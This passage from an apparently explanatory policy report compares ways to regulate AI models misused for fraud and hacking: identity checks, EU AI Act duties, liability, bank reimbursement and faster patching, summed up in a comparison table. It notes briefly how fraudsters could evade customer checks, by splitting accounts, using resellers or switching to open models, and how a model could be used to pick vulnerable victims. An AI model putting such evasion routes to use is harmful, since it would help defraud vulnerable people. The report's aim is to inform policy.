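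Verifying customers costs money, and decision models bring in very little revenue. A customer who judges 10,000 messages with Jev pays about 21 cents, so a $2 identity check would cost almost ten times as much as the service. A sensible rule might therefore apply only to large customers, such as those making over a million requests a month. A contractor screening a country's messages would pass that limit quickly, but someone with a million names to run through the model could stay under it by opening two accounts. The rule would also have to cover resellers, or customers could avoid it by buying access through them.

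The checks would not directly burden open developers, because people who download a model have no account with its maker. This also makes the checks easy to avoid. If they became annoying enough, some fraudsters would switch from Jev to Clef, which would reduce what providers can see without reducing fraud.

Sellers of computing power could also check their customers' identities. This would suit the largest hacking models, because most of their users have to rent machines. Checks that covered only very large jobs would also be a fairly small burden on open developers. But the checks would have to cover many foreign cloud companies, and a smaller version such as GLM-5.3-Flash may need less hardware.

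The opposite approach is to choose who gets early access rather than whom to exclude, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Companies can do this without a new law. It suits models that find software flaws, but only until someone publishes the weights of a model that is about as good. It is of little use for decision models because attackers can already get similar ones.

### Laws on what people do with a model

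Laws against fraud and hacking apply whether a criminal sorts victims with a decision model or a spreadsheet. They don't depend on training compute or licences, and they place almost no burden on open developers. But to enforce them, the police have to find the criminal, who is often in another country.

Police can still disrupt criminal hacking services from a distance. Uren describes Operation Endgame, an international campaign against such services. In June 2026 its organisers announced that they had taken down 106 servers and domains behind a network that spread malware through fake software updates, and that Dutch police had cleaned 14,971 infected websites. Some services that the campaign had hit earlier came back within months, including one that was disrupted in May 2024 and had returned by October, and Uren compares the work to mowing a lawn. But criminals had to spend time rebuilding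 their tools, and the security firm Proofpoint found that such operations made them trust one another less.

Every fraud needs to deliver messages and collect money, and taking down servers interferes with both, whichever model was used to choose the victims. Takedowns work better against a gang with a large network than against one person with a laptop.

Data protection law applies earlier, when personal data is collected or sold. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a lawful basis to do either with data about people in the EU. Swindlers will ignore that rule, but a data broker with an office and a bank account has more to lose. If fewer brokers sold detailed profiles, swindlers would have less information to give a decision model, and even a very good model can't infer much from a name and an email address.

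The AI Act also regulates some uses of AI regardless of the model's size. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists banned practices, including harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities and some predictions that a person will commit a crime. The first ban could well cover choosing targets because they are old or desperate. The page also lists sorting job applications and scoring people for credit as high-risk uses, which bring extra duties. A decision model used to choose whom to interview would therefore face stricter rules than the same model used to sort support tickets. The duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to December 2027. They will bind honest employers and banks much more effectively than criminals, and they can't stop a foreign intelligence service from scoring dissidents.

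### Who pays for the harm

The EU's new directive on defective products lets people sue software makers over defective products sold after 9 December 2026. It excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a business. It would probably help few victims of fraud, because a model that accurately picks out a trusting person isn't defective, and the directive compensates people only for injuries, damaged property and lost data.

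A broader liability law could change makers' behavior, perhaps too much. The hypothetical fraud took $400,000 from 800 people, and the company that sorted the names earned $21. If a court held the company liable for 1% of the losses, it would owe $4,000, about as much as it earns from 190 such jobs. A hosted service might respond by checking its customers. A volunteer who publishes weights earns nothing from them and can't check who uses them, so the safest response would be to stop publishing.

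It is better to put some of the cost on banks. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most people tricked by fraudsters into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving firms split the bill. If a bank faced a $400,000 bill for the invented fraud and could stop a quarter of the payments by spending $50,000 on better checks, it would have a good reason to do so, because the checks would cut its bill by $100,000. The bank doesn't need to know whether the fraudster used Jev, Clef or a list of golf posts. Customers may take less care when they expect a refund, and banks may delay honest payments, but none of this burdens people who publish models.

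Rescorla makes the general case for policies of this kind. He thinks open models are already so capable that it is impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models, so he would focus on the resulting harm.

### Faster patching

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the call to action of 22 June, takes the same approach to hacking. It warns that the most advanced models will transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". It asks the leaders of organisations to:

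- disconnect systems that don't need to be online
- install security updates faster
- replace old systems that no longer receive updates
- limit who can reach important systems, and check their identity properly
- rehearse for a break-in on the assumption that one will happen

The agencies admit that none of this advice is new. They also want software makers to make their products secure by default, and they encourage defenders to use AI themselves. The statement creates no legal duty, so organisations can still ignore the advice.

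It would help a lot if organisations followed it. In the earlier calculation, fixing half of the remaining flaws every two months instead of every 12 did more than twice as much good as delaying open models by another six months. Governments can pay for some of that work, especially in hospitals and local councils, and can require it of the companies that run power and water systems. Uren similarly concludes from the agencies' warning that governments should put less effort into mandatory guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own and private companies' systems.

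These measures apply to break-ins, whichever kind of model was used. They don't protect a lonely person who gets a convincing message and willingly sends money. Against that kind of fraud, payment checks by banks and message blocking by phone companies and social networks matter more than patches.

### How the options compare

| Option | Reach | Enforceability | Burden on open developers | Suits |
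|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Larger models; decision models uncertain | Good against companies selling in the EU | Low, because of the exemptions | Transparency, not misuse |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Most powerful models only | Fair before release, poor after it | High, but for few makers | Powerful models |
| US review extended to open weights | Most capable models | Weak while voluntary | Delay, and a possible ban | Powerful models |
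| Export licences for publishing weights | Potentially every model | Very poor once weights are public | Severe | Neither, except perhaps extreme cases |
| Controls on chips and rented computing | Models that need data centres | Fair, with gaps abroad | Low for small projects | Powerful models |
| Duties on hosting sites | Listed models of any size | Fair against ordinary users, poor against determined ones | Moderate to high | Powerful models |
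| Bans on named foreign models | Listed models, perhaps their descendants | Poor against attackers abroad | High for anyone building on them | Neither |
| Identity checks by hosted services | Hosted models of any size | Fair for large customers, poor for small jobs | None directly | Both, at high volume |
| Early access for vetted defenders | Closed models | Good until an equal model is public | None | Powerful models |
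| Fraud, hacking and data protection law | Every model | Poor across borders, better against companies | Very low | Both |
| Making banks reimburse fraud victims | Payment fraud, with any model | Good, because regulators supervise banks | None | Small models especially |
| Faster patching and stronger logins | Break-ins, with any model | Depends on money and staff | None | Both |

The ratings are judgements, and some could change quickly. A court ruling that weights are speech would weaken the US options for controlling their release. An agreement between the US and China would make duties on hosts and cloud companies much easier to enforce.

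For small decision models, the worthwhile measures are those that don't depend on controlling the model: bank reimbursement, policing, limits on the sale of personal data, and identity checks for very large customers. Reviews before release and controls on computing make sense only for models that are expensive to train or run and can do severe damage, because there are few enough of them for regulators to handle.

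That division would fail if someone built a small model that was far better than others at identifying people to exploit. None of the compute thresholds would cover it. The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, but only if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and a model that did only one thing well probably wouldn't qualify. A law to cover it would need an accuracy threshold like the one suggested earlier.
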